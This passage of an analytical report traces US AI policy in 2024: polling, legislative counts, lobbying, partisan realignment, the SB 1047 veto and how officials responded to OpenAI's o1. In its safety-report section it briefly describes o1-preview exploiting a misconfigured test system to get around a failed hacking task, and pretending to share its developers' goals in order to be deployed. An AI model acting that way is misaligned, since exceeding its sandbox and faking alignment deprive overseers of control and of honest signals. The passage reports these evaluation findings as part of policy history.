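The series also cannot show how people responded to o1 or o3. Pew ran its 2024 survey a month before OpenAI released o1-preview, and the next one in June 2025, after the full release of o3. Concern was one point lower in the later survey. DeepSeek's R1 and a change of president also came between the two, so even a large shift in concern would have been hard to attribute to OpenAI's models.

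The total held steady, but *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports opposite trends by age. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share who were more concerned than excited fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it dipped from 42% to 39% in 2024, then rose to 55% in 2026. The older group's answers look something like habituation, but the younger group's do not, even though younger adults had far more experience with the product.

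By early 2025, 58% of adults under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 10% of those aged 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Among all adults, the share was 18% in 2023, 23% in 2024, 34% in 2025 and 44% in 2026. Pew changed the question in 2026 to cover other chatbots too, so the last increase is less certain than the earlier ones.

These percentages limit what habituation can explain. In 2024 about three quarters of American adults had never used ChatGPT, so most of them could only have got used to news about AI, not to using it. Pew Research Center's *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT*, based on a survey of 5,123 adults in February and March 2025, found that 20% had heard nothing about the chatbot. But Pew's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found in June 2025 that 95% had heard at least a little about AI in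 general.

Public opinion on specific effects of AI kept changing after general concern levelled off. Pew asked in August 2024 and June 2026 how AI would affect the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. The share expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% to 71% overall, and from 61% to 73% among adults under 30.

### The official record for 2024 and 2025

Official activity on AI mostly increased in 2024. The broadest figures come from Stanford's annual AI Index. Each edition counts some things differently, so the table below compares years only where both numbers come from the same edition.

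| Measure | Edition | Earlier year | Later year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of AI in legislatures worldwide | 2024 | 1,247 (2022) | 2,175 (2023) | +74% |
| Mentions of AI in legislatures worldwide | 2025 | 1,557 (2023) | 1,889 (2024) | +21% |
| Bills on AI proposed in the US Congress | 2024 | 88 (2022) | 181 (2023) | +106% |
| Bills on AI proposed in the US Congress | 2025 | 171 (2023) | 221 (2024) | +29% |
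| AI laws passed by US states | 2025 | 49 (2023) | 131 (2024) | +167% |
| US federal regulations on AI | 2025 | 25 (2023) | 59 (2024) | +136% |
| Witnesses at congressional hearings on AI | 2026 | 131 (2023) | 102 (2025) | −22% |

Parliamentary mentions of AI rose 21% from 2023 to 2024, but comparing the 2023 figure in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) with the 2024 figure in the next edition gives a fall of 13%. The 2024 edition covered 80 countries. The next covered 75 countries and territories, and counted each session once, however many times speakers mentioned AI in it. This greatly changed some countries' totals. Britain's was 1,490 for 2016 to 2023 in the 2024 edition but 710 for 2016 to 2024 in the next. The method hardly affected Spain's total, since its 886 mentions up to 2023 and 314 in 2024 add up to the 1,200 in the later edition.

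The state figures have a similar problem. The 2024 edition counted 38 state laws for 2023 and the 2025 edition counted 49, probably because it used a commercial tracker to add laws that did not contain the words "artificial intelligence". The 2026 edition from Stanford HAI counts 150 state laws for 2025, but its stated method includes only laws containing the phrase. If the 2024 total included laws without it, growth after 2024 was somewhat faster than the increase from 131 in 2024 to 150 in 2025 suggests.

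The number of AI bills in Congress rose less sharply in 2024 than in 2023, but the 2024 rise may be more meaningful. The start of a new Congress had probably inflated the 2023 figure. Members usually introduce fewer bills in a Congress's second year, but in 2024 they introduced more on AI. Only four became law. Committee reports also mentioned AI more often. Their mentions totaled 48 by the end of 2023 and 136 by the end of that Congress a year later, which implies about 88 in 2024.

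Hearings are the exception. The number of witnesses in 2025 was more than a fifth below its 2023 peak. Members may have grown bored, or they may have learned enough that they no longer needed the kind of introductory hearings held in 2023. Industry's share of witnesses grew from 27% in the Congress of 2023–24 to 37% in the next one, while universities' share fell from 25% to 15%.

All these counts include measures that have little to do with AI. Stanford HAI classified only two of the 28 national laws it found for 2023 as mainly about AI. The state laws for 2024 include a New York act that makes social media companies publish their terms of service. For federal regulations, the researchers searched the government's official journal for "artificial intelligence". The health department issued 14 of the 59 regulations they found for 2024, more than any other source.

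The total number of regulations can also stay steady while policy changes direction. The number of federal regulations was almost the same in 2025, at 58, but the President's office now issued 28 of them, including orders to remove rules on AI developers and to challenge state AI laws.

### Deepfakes and other narrow topics

Much of the activity in 2024 concerned particular uses of AI. Deepfakes, which are AI-generated images, audio or video of real people doing or saying things they never did, were among the most common subjects of state laws. Five states had laws on election deepfakes before 2024. The 2025 AI Index says in its summary that 15 more states adopted them that year, but its main text gives the number as 12. If each passed one law, that would be about a tenth of the 131 state AI laws passed that year. By the end of 2024, 25 states had laws against sexual deepfakes of people of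 any age, and another five had laws that protected only minors.

Deepfakes had advantages as a political subject. Legislators could see what a fake video of a candidate would do, and might be targets themselves. They could adapt existing rules on campaign advertising and fraud instead of creating a new kind of regulator. The November election also gave them a deadline. Alabama, for example, made it a crime to distribute deceptive AI-generated media within 90 days of an election in order to mislead voters or harm a candidate. In Kingdon's terms, the problem, the proposal and the political mood had come together.

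Policy on AI discrimination was also well developed. Colorado passed a law in May 2024 requiring companies to guard against discrimination when they use AI for important decisions such as hiring and housing. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told employers that existing law on credit reports also covered algorithmic scores used to hire or promote workers.

o1 had little bearing on any of this. A model that is better at mathematics and programming does not make a fake recording more convincing or a hiring tool more biased. On 17 September 2024, five days after the release of o1-preview, California's governor announced three new laws on election deepfakes. The governor was plainly paying attention to AI that week, but to a kind of AI that had been in public use for some time. Narrow laws were also easier to pass than rules for the most capable models, partly because of lobbying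 and party politics.

### Interest in AI and alarm at new models

In 2024, governments passed more laws on AI, issued more regulations and discussed it more often than in the year of ChatGPT's greatest political influence. This rules out the broadest version of the habituation explanation, that governments lost interest in AI. A narrower version is still possible, in which officials kept working on AI but reacted less and less to each new model.

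Yearly totals cannot test this because they combine routine discussion with reactions to new models. Suppose a parliament discusses AI in 10 sessions a month during the first year, plus 20 extra sessions after a startling new model comes out, for a total of 140. In the second year, AI comes up in 14 sessions a month as routine business, but an equally capable new model leads to only two extra sessions, for a total of 170. Discussion of AI has grown by 21%, the same as the real increase in 2024, even though the response to a new model has fallen by 90%.

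Testing the narrower version would require weekly or monthly counts around a series of releases, for both officials and the press. The news study by Ryazanov and colleagues used monthly counts, but it ended in May 2023, before there were many releases to compare. Pew's surveys are about a year apart and cover AI in general.

Even a fall in the response to each model could have causes other than habituation, including those already described. Press reports by November 2024 that AI progress had slowed could also have made officials less alarmed. An unfamiliar kind of event would test habituation better than another new model from an American company.

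## Who was shaping AI policy by mid-2024

Governments may also have reacted less to new models because different people had gained influence over AI policy. In 2023, four groups in the United States supported federal oversight of AI, each with different aims. The Biden administration wanted to know when companies trained very powerful models, but it also worried about harm that software was already doing. During the week of the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris asked a London audience whether losing a health plan because of a faulty algorithm was not "existential" for the patient (Fortune, 2024).

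Some senators from both parties wanted a regulator. In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley, who had led the May hearing, proposed an independent body to license developers of advanced models. Heads of AI labs, such as Altman, wanted licensing for systems more powerful than their current products. Safety organisations feared that people might lose control of such systems, and asked for mandatory testing or a pause in development.

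These groups agreed that the federal government should act but disagreed about what it should do. TIME (2024) reported that many companies were publicly open to regulation but tended to argue for permissive or voluntary rules in closed meetings.

### The growth of lobbying

Organisations that lobby the US government must disclose every quarter what they lobbied about. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, used these disclosures to identify lobbyists who had mentioned AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres, though 90% of those it found for 2025 had mentioned AI itself.

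| Year | Organisations lobbying on AI | Individual lobbyists | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 315 | 1,311 | 11% |
| 2021 | 283 | 1,269 | 10% |
| 2022 | 304 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 594 | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | 821 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | 1,024 | 3,570 | 26% |

Other counts are lower, partly because they use fewer search terms. *AI Lobby Expands*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, found 460 organisations lobbying on AI in 2023 and more than 550 in the first half of 2024. A Financial Times count, summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC*, was about the same in the first halves of 2024 and 2025. Growth may therefore have slowed sooner than the table suggests.

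The number of organisations lobbying on AI almost doubled in 2023, when Washington was most interested in restraining AI, and rose by another 38% in 2024. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* reports that 323 lobbyists approached the White House about AI in the first quarter of 2023 and 931 in the last quarter, when Biden signed the executive order. Companies were partly responding to the political reaction to ChatGPT.

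The lobbying disclosures do not show what lobbyists asked for, so a hospital that wants to use AI to read scans counts the same as an AI lab that opposes licensing. Public Citizen found that technology firms hired only a fifth of the AI lobbyists in 2023, although corporations and their trade groups together hired 85%.

OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023, its first year of lobbying, to $1.7 million in 2024, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). By the middle of 2024, it had already spent $800,000 and had 15 outside lobbyists, up from three the year before. It still spent much less than Meta, which spent $24.2 million in 2024.

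Companies that spent more on lobbying did not always oppose safety rules more. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1 million. Anthropic's lobbying in the next quarter included export controls and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

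### Investors and open models

Some of the most determined opponents of safety rules were investors. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has stakes in many AI start-ups. In *Politics and the Future* (14 December 2023), its co-founder Ben Horowitz announced that the firm would support political candidates for the first time. Bloomberg Law reported that he accused the largest technology companies of wanting regulation that would protect their monopolies (*Andreessen Horowitz to Back Pro-Tech Political Candidates*, 2023). In *The Little Tech Agenda* (5 July 2024), Horowitz and his co-founder, Marc Andreessen, called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups.

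The firm spent far more on campaigns than on lobbying, but much of that money had little to do with AI. By July 2024 it had given nearly $50 million to political action committees. Most of this went to a committee that promotes cryptocurrency, according to *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (Karpf, 2024). The executive order's reporting rule did not yet affect small companies, so the investors were presumably objecting mainly to rules that might follow.

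More specifically, they objected that a rule making developers responsible for misuse could stop companies from releasing open models at all. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Meta and several smaller companies released models this way. After publishing the weights, a developer can't watch for misuse or cut off a user, as a company that offers its model only through its own website can.

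a16z's *AI for Startups* argued that open models give start-ups and academics something to build on and let outsiders check the technology. *AI Lobby Expands* ends with a related proposal to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying models. IBM's Montgomery had proposed much the same to the Senate in 2023. Safety organisations replied that openness makes a dangerous model worse, because users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall it.

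By the spring of 2024, IBM and Meta were leading a loosely coordinated campaign against strict rules for the most capable models, with support from the chipmaker Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the businessman Charles Koch. Senators, who had heard mainly from OpenAI when they discussed licensing a year earlier, now heard from large companies that licensing would hurt.

### The argument from competition with China

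Opponents of safety rules also warned that the United States would fall behind China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this fear to 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started a huge state project to build artificial general intelligence, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones.

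Under Biden, officials used the argument mainly to justify restrictions on China. The chip controls of October 2022 followed a 2021 report by a national commission that recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and five times as much military spending on AI. After ChatGPT, some officials came to believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence would gain a lasting advantage. An official who believed this might demand strict security at American laboratories or want them to move as fast as possible.

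In 2024 investors used the argument against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for the most powerful models. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would let China take the lead. Transformer argues that such warnings misread Chinese policy. China's main AI plan does not mention artificial general intelligence and focuses on spreading existing AI through the economy, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power as a serious state project would require. China could still overtake American companies without trying to win a race to artificial general intelligence. The warnings also did not address whether safety tests would slow American companies enough to matter.

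Polled voters did not share the investors' priorities. In late June 2024, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group concerned about AI risks, found that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful approach over moving as fast as possible, TIME reported. But few people ranked AI among the issues that mattered most to them, so politicians could ignore this preference with little political risk.

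### The Republican platform and Trump's new supporters

Donald Trump promised at an Iowa rally in December 2023 to cancel Biden's executive order on AI, according to The Washington Times (2024). The Republican Party (2024) adopted this promise in its platform of 8 July, which had two sentences on AI. The party called the order "dangerous" and said it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". It instead supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". None of the platform's twenty headline promises concerned AI.

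GZERO Media pointed out that Republicans did not explain how Biden's executive order held back innovation or what an AI policy based on free speech would involve. They objected partly to Biden's method. In R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, policy analyst Adam Thierer called the platform passage a predictable backlash against making AI law by executive decree.

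Democrats listed the order among the administration's achievements in their platform, approved in August, but technology was not one of their main priorities, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the Democratic and Republican Parties Say About Tech Policy*. Center for AI Policy's *Democratic Platform Nails AI Strategy But Flubs AI Tactics* (2024) noted that they also took credit for asking a government agency to set standards for testing powerful models before release. The analyst Anton Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, argues that this left safety policy in the worst position, because Republicans associated it closely enough with Democrats to oppose it and Democrats did not care enough to fight for it.

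In July 2024 Musk, Andreessen and Horowitz all endorsed Trump. Andreessen and Horowitz discussed their choice on their podcast on 16 July, along with cryptocurrency and taxes (Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Trump Vs. Biden*). According to Fortune, Horowitz read out the passage on repealing the order, called it a good plan, and said he and Andreessen had discussed the proposals with Trump over dinner. Trump said in June that "tech guys" in California had given his campaign $12 million, and that they had never done that before.

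Trump's running mate, Senator JD Vance of Ohio, was a former venture capitalist. At a Senate hearing in July, Vance said that premature regulation would entrench the dominant technology companies. Schaake, the former member of the European Parliament, had made a similar point about OpenAI's licensing proposal a year earlier, so Republicans were not the only ones suspicious of that proposal.

Trump's new supporters did not all oppose safety rules. Musk had signed the pause letter in 2023 and supported SB 1047 in August 2024. Trump himself barely discussed AI, and mentioned it in his 92-minute convention speech only to say how much electricity it would need. A lobbyist for a software trade group told Fortune that the Trump and Biden administrations had approached AI in similar ways. In 2019 Trump had ordered agencies to prioritise AI research and protect civil liberties.

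### Capture or learning

Opinion in Congress had begun to change before the campaign reached this stage. In February 2024 Obernolte and Lieu became joint chairs of a bipartisan House task force on AI. In an interview that April, Obernolte called licences for the most advanced models "the wrong path" and said that scepticism about them seemed to be spreading. He said his colleagues had become "much more realistic" and still expected AI to do serious harm, but not to take over the world.

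Obernolte is weak evidence of a change of mind, because he had long dismissed fears of evil robots, as the Press Herald reported. He did support some regulation, and after the 2024 election he wanted federal rules that would survive changes of government, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress*. Lieu's position had changed more. In 2023 he said he was "freaked out" by the most advanced models, but in 2024 he said that being scared was not a basis for legislation and that he would need to know what threat or harm a law was meant to stop. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, thought that people became more comfortable with the steps the government had already taken as they learned more about the models.

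Critics of the industry see this as capture, in which companies had gained control of the policy that was supposed to restrain them. The AI Now Institute, a research group, points out that Altman went from calling regulation essential to lobbying against a minor safety measure in fifteen months. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024 and argued that such rules should be federal. But it had not abandoned oversight, since it also supported a Senate bill to give the US AI safety institute a legal basis. A company can accept an institute that tests models with their developers' agreement much more easily than a regulator that can refuse a licence.

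Some lobbyists agreed that they had succeeded. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reported that lobbyists and lawmakers pointed to the lack of AI legislation as proof. The lobbyists worked mainly by explaining the technology. Craig Albright, whose trade group included Microsoft and OpenAI, said they were "pushing on an open door" because members wanted to learn. Beyer said the lobbyists' constant message was not to copy the European Union. The MIT researcher Max Tegmark compared an academic's position to trying to explain something in the front row of a heavy metal concert.

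Supporters of the change say lawmakers had learned that the early fears lacked evidence. Casado (2024), in *a16z partner Martin Casado*, argued in December that policy should rest on evidence and not on "existential angst". Millions of people had used chatbots for well over a year without a catastrophe. But licensing was meant for future systems, and the safety of existing chatbots is weak evidence that those will be safe.

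The learning and capture readings may both be right about the same meetings, since lawmakers can learn true things about AI from people who are paid to leave other things out. The readings differ more clearly on what to expect when the evidence changes. A lawmaker who had dropped regulation for lack of evidence would return to it when a specific danger appears, while a captured lawmaker would find new reasons to wait. According to his office, Rep. Jay Obernolte was a lead sponsor in July 2026 of the FRONTIER Act, which would require transparency and independent assessments from the few companies that develop the most powerful models. That fits learning better than capture, although political conditions had also changed by then. The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, notes that an industry body and several AI companies praised his task force's December 2024 report.

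In Leicht's account, politicians in 2023 knew that they did not understand AI, so they welcomed experts who could explain it, and some of those experts recommended safety policies in the same conversation. By 2024 politicians knew more, but often overestimated their knowledge. Safety advocates had also become one lobby among many, and their opponents could look up which side the advocates had taken on SB 1047. This explanation does not depend on capture or better evidence. Jess Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, suggests other possible causes, including competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition.

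### Philanthropic money

Some critics say money had shaped the agenda of 2023 too. One of the main aims of Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was to reduce the risk of global catastrophes. It funded two research organisations that advised on AI policy, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Because it had given OpenAI $30 million and had close links with Anthropic, opponents could present its support for safety rules as help for established laboratories.

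The AI Now Institute argues that donors and governments drew policy away from present harms such as discrimination by focusing on the risk of human extinction. In its view, this focus also brought governments closer to the industry, because the safety institutes relied on companies for expertise and cooperation.

Defenders of the funding find it odd that reporters treat corporate lobbying as normal and philanthropy as sinister. They argue that a foundation has no product whose profits depend on the rules, and that companies had far more lobbyists. But the comparison of lobbyists is incomplete because disclosures leave out grants to research organisations and fellowships. A better reply is that many of the warnings came from established scientists such as Hinton and Bengio, who did not need a foundation to be heard. Donors may have helped those warnings reach officials but did not invent the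 concern.

The foundation's funding helped both sides of the later argument. Former CSET staff helped design the 2022 chip controls, and Transformer lists CSET and RAND among the groups that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China. Some of the foundation's money therefore strengthened the idea of a race with China, which investors later used to argue against safety rules. Transformer discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is its main funder.

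### What had changed before o1

Most of these changes came before OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. Licensing had been losing support in Congress since at least April. Trump had promised nine months earlier to cancel the executive order, and the Republican platform was two months old. Senior Democrats had also changed their emphasis. In May, Schumer and three other senators from both parties published the plan that came out of the Insight Forums. They asked for at least $32 billion a year for civilian AI research and left detailed rules to the committees.

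The people in office had changed much less. Biden was still President, and Democrats controlled the Senate. By late October 2024, federal agencies had completed more than a hundred actions required by the executive order, all on schedule, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). On 29 August the US AI safety institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models. The Senate bill to establish the institute in law had sponsors from both parties, and a committee had approved it in July. In April two Republican senators, a Democrat and an independent had proposed federal oversight of models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction.

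California's legislature passed SB 1047 in late August, and the governor vetoed it after o1's release. The dispute over the bill did not follow party lines. On 15 August, eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to the governor to warn that it could harm innovation in the state. Six days later, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

A changed coalition can therefore explain why Congress was unlikely to respond to o1 with a licensing law, since support for one had weakened months earlier. It does not explain well any lack of interest from the White House or Senate committees, because the executive order's reporting rule was still in force and a Democratic committee chair could hold a hearing on o1 without Republican votes. It better explains the reaction to o3, because OpenAI announced o3 after Trump won the election.

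## o1 and the election campaign, September to November 2024

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, two days after the only debate between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. Congress had just returned from its summer break and would leave again on 25 September to campaign. In California, the governor had until the end of the month to sign or veto SB 1047. A Senate hearing and the governor's decision gave officials two early opportunities to react to the model.

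### What OpenAI released

The best results OpenAI published that day came from the full o1, which it did not release until 5 December. Subscribers got o1-preview, an earlier version that was clearly weaker at mathematics and programming. OpenAI compared both with GPT-4o, giving each model one attempt per question on the mathematics and science tests.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
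| AIME 2024, a US school mathematics exam | 9% | 45% | 74% |
| Codeforces programming contests, rank among human competitors | 11th percentile | 62nd percentile | 89th percentile |
| GPQA Diamond, hard science questions | 51% | 73% | 77% |
| Physics questions only | 60% | 89% | 93% |
| Chemistry questions only | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Biology questions only | 62% | 66% | 69% |

OpenAI also recruited experts with PhDs to answer the science questions, and o1 scored higher than they did. OpenAI warned that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in every respect. Most of o1's gain over GPT-4o came from physics and chemistry. In biology, the science that worried governments most, it gained only about eight points.

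Results in a programming contest also depended heavily on test-time compute. OpenAI gave a version of o1 extra training in programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points and ranked in the 49th percentile. When OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

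Access was narrower than it had been for ChatGPT. In its product announcement, OpenAI (2024) offered o1-preview immediately to subscribers on the Plus plan, which cost $20 a month, and on the Team plan for small groups. Universities and large companies got access the following week. Plus and Team subscribers could send 30 messages a week, a limit OpenAI raised to 50 on 17 September. Free users got neither o1-preview nor o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper version, though OpenAI said it planned to give them o1-mini.

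Software developers needed to be in OpenAI's highest usage tier to use o1-preview. A year later, that tier required $1,000 of past spending, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Developers paid $15 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and $60 per million tokens of output, including the hidden chain of thought. An answer that took 10,000 tokens of reasoning therefore cost about 60 cents.

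The preview also could not browse the web or accept files or images. OpenAI told customers that GPT-4o would be more capable "for many common cases". A senator's office could easily have bought a subscription, but using o1 took some effort.

### The "medium" rating

OpenAI rated each new model under its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules the company had written for itself. The framework covered cybersecurity, persuasion, the model's ability to act autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI rated the risk in each category as low, medium, high or critical. It could release a model only if it scored medium or lower after safety measures, and could develop it further only if it scored high or lower.

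In a safety report published with the model, OpenAI (2024) rated o1-preview medium risk for persuasion and for weapons, and low for the other two categories. Firstpost's *OpenAI's o1 model aka Strawberry can create bioweapons* (2024) described this as the highest risk level the company had ever given a model, but only the medium rating for weapons was new, since OpenAI had already rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion.

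That rating meant less than the Firstpost headline implied. OpenAI had concluded that o1-preview could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It said the model could not enable non-experts to make one, because that takes practical laboratory skills, but that this ability to help experts might be an early sign of what later models would do.

In one test behind the rating, biologists with PhDs compared models' answers with human experts' answers, without knowing in advance which would be better. They judged accuracy, clarity and how easy the procedures would be to carry out. For accuracy, they preferred GPT-4o's answers 51.5% of the time, about the same as chance, and o1-preview's 72.4% of the time. The o1-preview version tested had not had its final safety training, so the figure measures the model's knowledge, not what a customer could get from it. The company therefore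 had some basis for both its caution and its reassurance.

The report also described a hacking exercise that might have interested legislators. The computer that o1-preview was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a badly configured part of the test system, used it to start a new copy of the target, and read the secret text it was looking for. OpenAI called the behaviour benign but said it reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking", meaning that the model had gained extra resources to reach its goal.

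Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that o1-preview sometimes pretended to share its developers' goals when this would get it deployed. Apollo had designed the test scenarios to encourage this behaviour and did not think the model could cause a catastrophe in this way.

Other outside results were less striking. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, found that o1-preview was no better at long autonomous tasks than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was already on sale. But METR got access to o1-preview only on 3 September and finished on 9 September. It could not confidently say how capable the model was, and thought many of its failures were fixable. An official who read the whole report could reasonably have concluded that o1 gave reason to worry about later models but did not itself require an urgent response.

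### The Senate hearing of 17 September

Five days after the release, Blumenthal and Hawley held another hearing in the Judiciary subcommittee where Altman had testified in 2023. They invited people who had worked inside AI companies. William Saunders had spent three years at OpenAI, and Helen Toner, by then at CSET, had served on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Margaret Mitchell had done research at Google, and David Evan Harris had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Meta.

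Near the start of his opening statement, Saunders called o1 "the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk" and said it could help experts plan to reproduce a known threat (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). This accurately described OpenAI's rating. He warned that developers might miss such abilities without rigorous testing, and said OpenAI had repeatedly put release dates ahead of rigour. He thought artificial general intelligence might be only three years away.

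Saunders was less accurate about programming. He had trained for years for an international computing contest, and he told the senators that o1 had gone from failing to qualify for it to winning a gold medal. No senator questioned the claim. He left out that the gold-medal score required 10,000 submissions per problem, and that the model's result was average under the normal rules.

Toner described a reason officials might overlook o1, though she didn't mention the model itself. In Hendrix's (2024) *Transcript*, she said the biggest disconnect between insiders and the public concerned artificial general intelligence. She said people in policy discussions treated human-level AI as science fiction or marketing, while many people inside the leading companies took it seriously as a goal they might reach in ten or twenty years. Some thought it could take as little as one to three. She therefore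 argued against waiting to see what happened, and proposed modest measures such as transparency rules, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers.

Seven senators spoke at the hearing, and none asked a question about o1 or its biological risk rating.

| Senator | Main subjects of questions |
|---|---|
| Richard Blumenthal, Democrat | Company safety teams, whistleblowers, foreign election interference, sexual images of children |
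| Josh Hawley, Republican | Whether Altman had told the truth about OpenAI's safety work, competition with China |
| Richard Durbin, Democrat | Whether the government had enough expertise to regulate AI |
| John Kennedy, Republican | Labels for AI content, licensing, legal liability |
| Amy Klobuchar, Democrat | Payment for journalism, election deepfakes |
| Alex Padilla, Democrat | The US AI safety institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, how training data affects a model |
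| Marsha Blackburn, Republican | Privacy, and the difference between systems that think and systems that act |

Some questions came close to addressing o1. Padilla asked what success would look like for the new testing agreements, under which OpenAI had already given the British and American institutes early access to a version of o1. Blumenthal asked Saunders about a former colleague's complaint that OpenAI was not preparing for its next models. Saunders replied that future systems might help novices make biological weapons, and Blumenthal moved on to the next witness.

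The senators took advanced AI seriously. In his opening remarks, Blumenthal said that machines as clever as people were no longer far off, and mentioned the prediction of one to three years. He and Hawley already wanted to license developers of powerful models, so Saunders was telling them something they broadly believed. Near the end, Harris argued that it might not matter much when artificial general intelligence arrived, because liability, licensing and labelling would help with deepfakes and discrimination as well as catastrophe. Blumenthal agreed, and said existing abuses were reason enough to act at once.

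That argument helps explain why o1 made so little difference even to sympathetic legislators. If one law would deal with every AI problem, a new model adds little to the case for it. The easiest problems to explain are also the ones voters already recognise. Kennedy told the witnesses that the American people did not understand them, and that often he didn't either.

The hearing had little direct effect. Blumenthal hoped to have the text of a licensing bill "very, very shortly", but that Congress ended in January 2025 without passing one. The witnesses had asked for whistleblower protection because of their experience at AI companies, rather than anything o1 could do. That proposal continued into the next Congress. In May 2025 Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who by then chaired the full Judiciary Committee, introduced a bill to protect AI company employees who report dangers.

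### The veto of SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was the most direct test of whether o1 could affect a decision. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February, and the State Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. OpenAI released o1 two weeks later, so only Governor Gavin Newsom could take the model into account.

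The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, test whether a model could cause "critical harm", and take precautions against it. Such harms included cyberattacks on infrastructure and help with weapons of mass destruction. Developers would also have had to be able to shut down any model under their control. The state could have sued a developer that neglected these duties if its model caused a disaster. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, also lists protection for whistleblowers and a public computing centre for researchers and start-ups, which would have supported AI development.

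Supporters of SB 1047 soon used o1 in their campaign. After OpenAI published the model's risk rating, Bengio said the rating made such a law more urgent, according to Benzinga's *ChatGPT Creator OpenAI Says Its Latest Models Pose Bioweapons Creation Risk*. OpenAI's position was awkward because it opposed the bill while reporting the kind of ability that the bill would have required it to test for.

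Newsom discussed the bill at a conference run by the software company Salesforce on 17 September, the day of the Senate hearing. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About Chilling Effect of AI Bill* (2024) reported that he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. He said of California's lead in AI, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that."

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, 17 days after o1's release. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) gives three main objections. The bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. It put strict requirements on large systems even when they did simple things, regardless of whether they were used for important decisions or with sensitive data. It was also not based on enough evidence about how AI was developing. The message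 does not mention o1 or OpenAI's risk rating.

Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that the state should leave the subject to Congress. He also announced that outside experts would help the state develop safeguards. Their work contributed to SB 53, a narrower law enacted a year later.

Critics doubted that these were his real reasons. The blogger thezvi argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that Newsom would have been even less likely to sign a bill covering smaller models, and that he was probably worried about industry. Newsom's remarks at the conference support this. Thad Kousser, a political scientist quoted by KQED, was more charitable. He suggested that a veto may have looked like the safer choice because few people in Sacramento could predict how the bill would affect AI companies, and many of those companies were calling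 it dangerous.

### Test-time compute and rules based on training cost

o1 strengthened the case for Newsom's complaint about training thresholds, because test-time compute could improve a model's results without more training. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score on the school mathematics exam from 74% to 83%, and using a scoring program to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%.

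A developer might therefore train a model for less than $100 million, let it reason at length, and match a more expensive model that the law covered. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #42* noted that future models might use test-time compute to get around limits on training. The organisation was not hostile to SB 1047, since its campaigning arm had co-sponsored the bill. A regulator can't easily solve this by adding test-time compute to the total, because customers use much of it after release and nobody knows in advance how much they will use.

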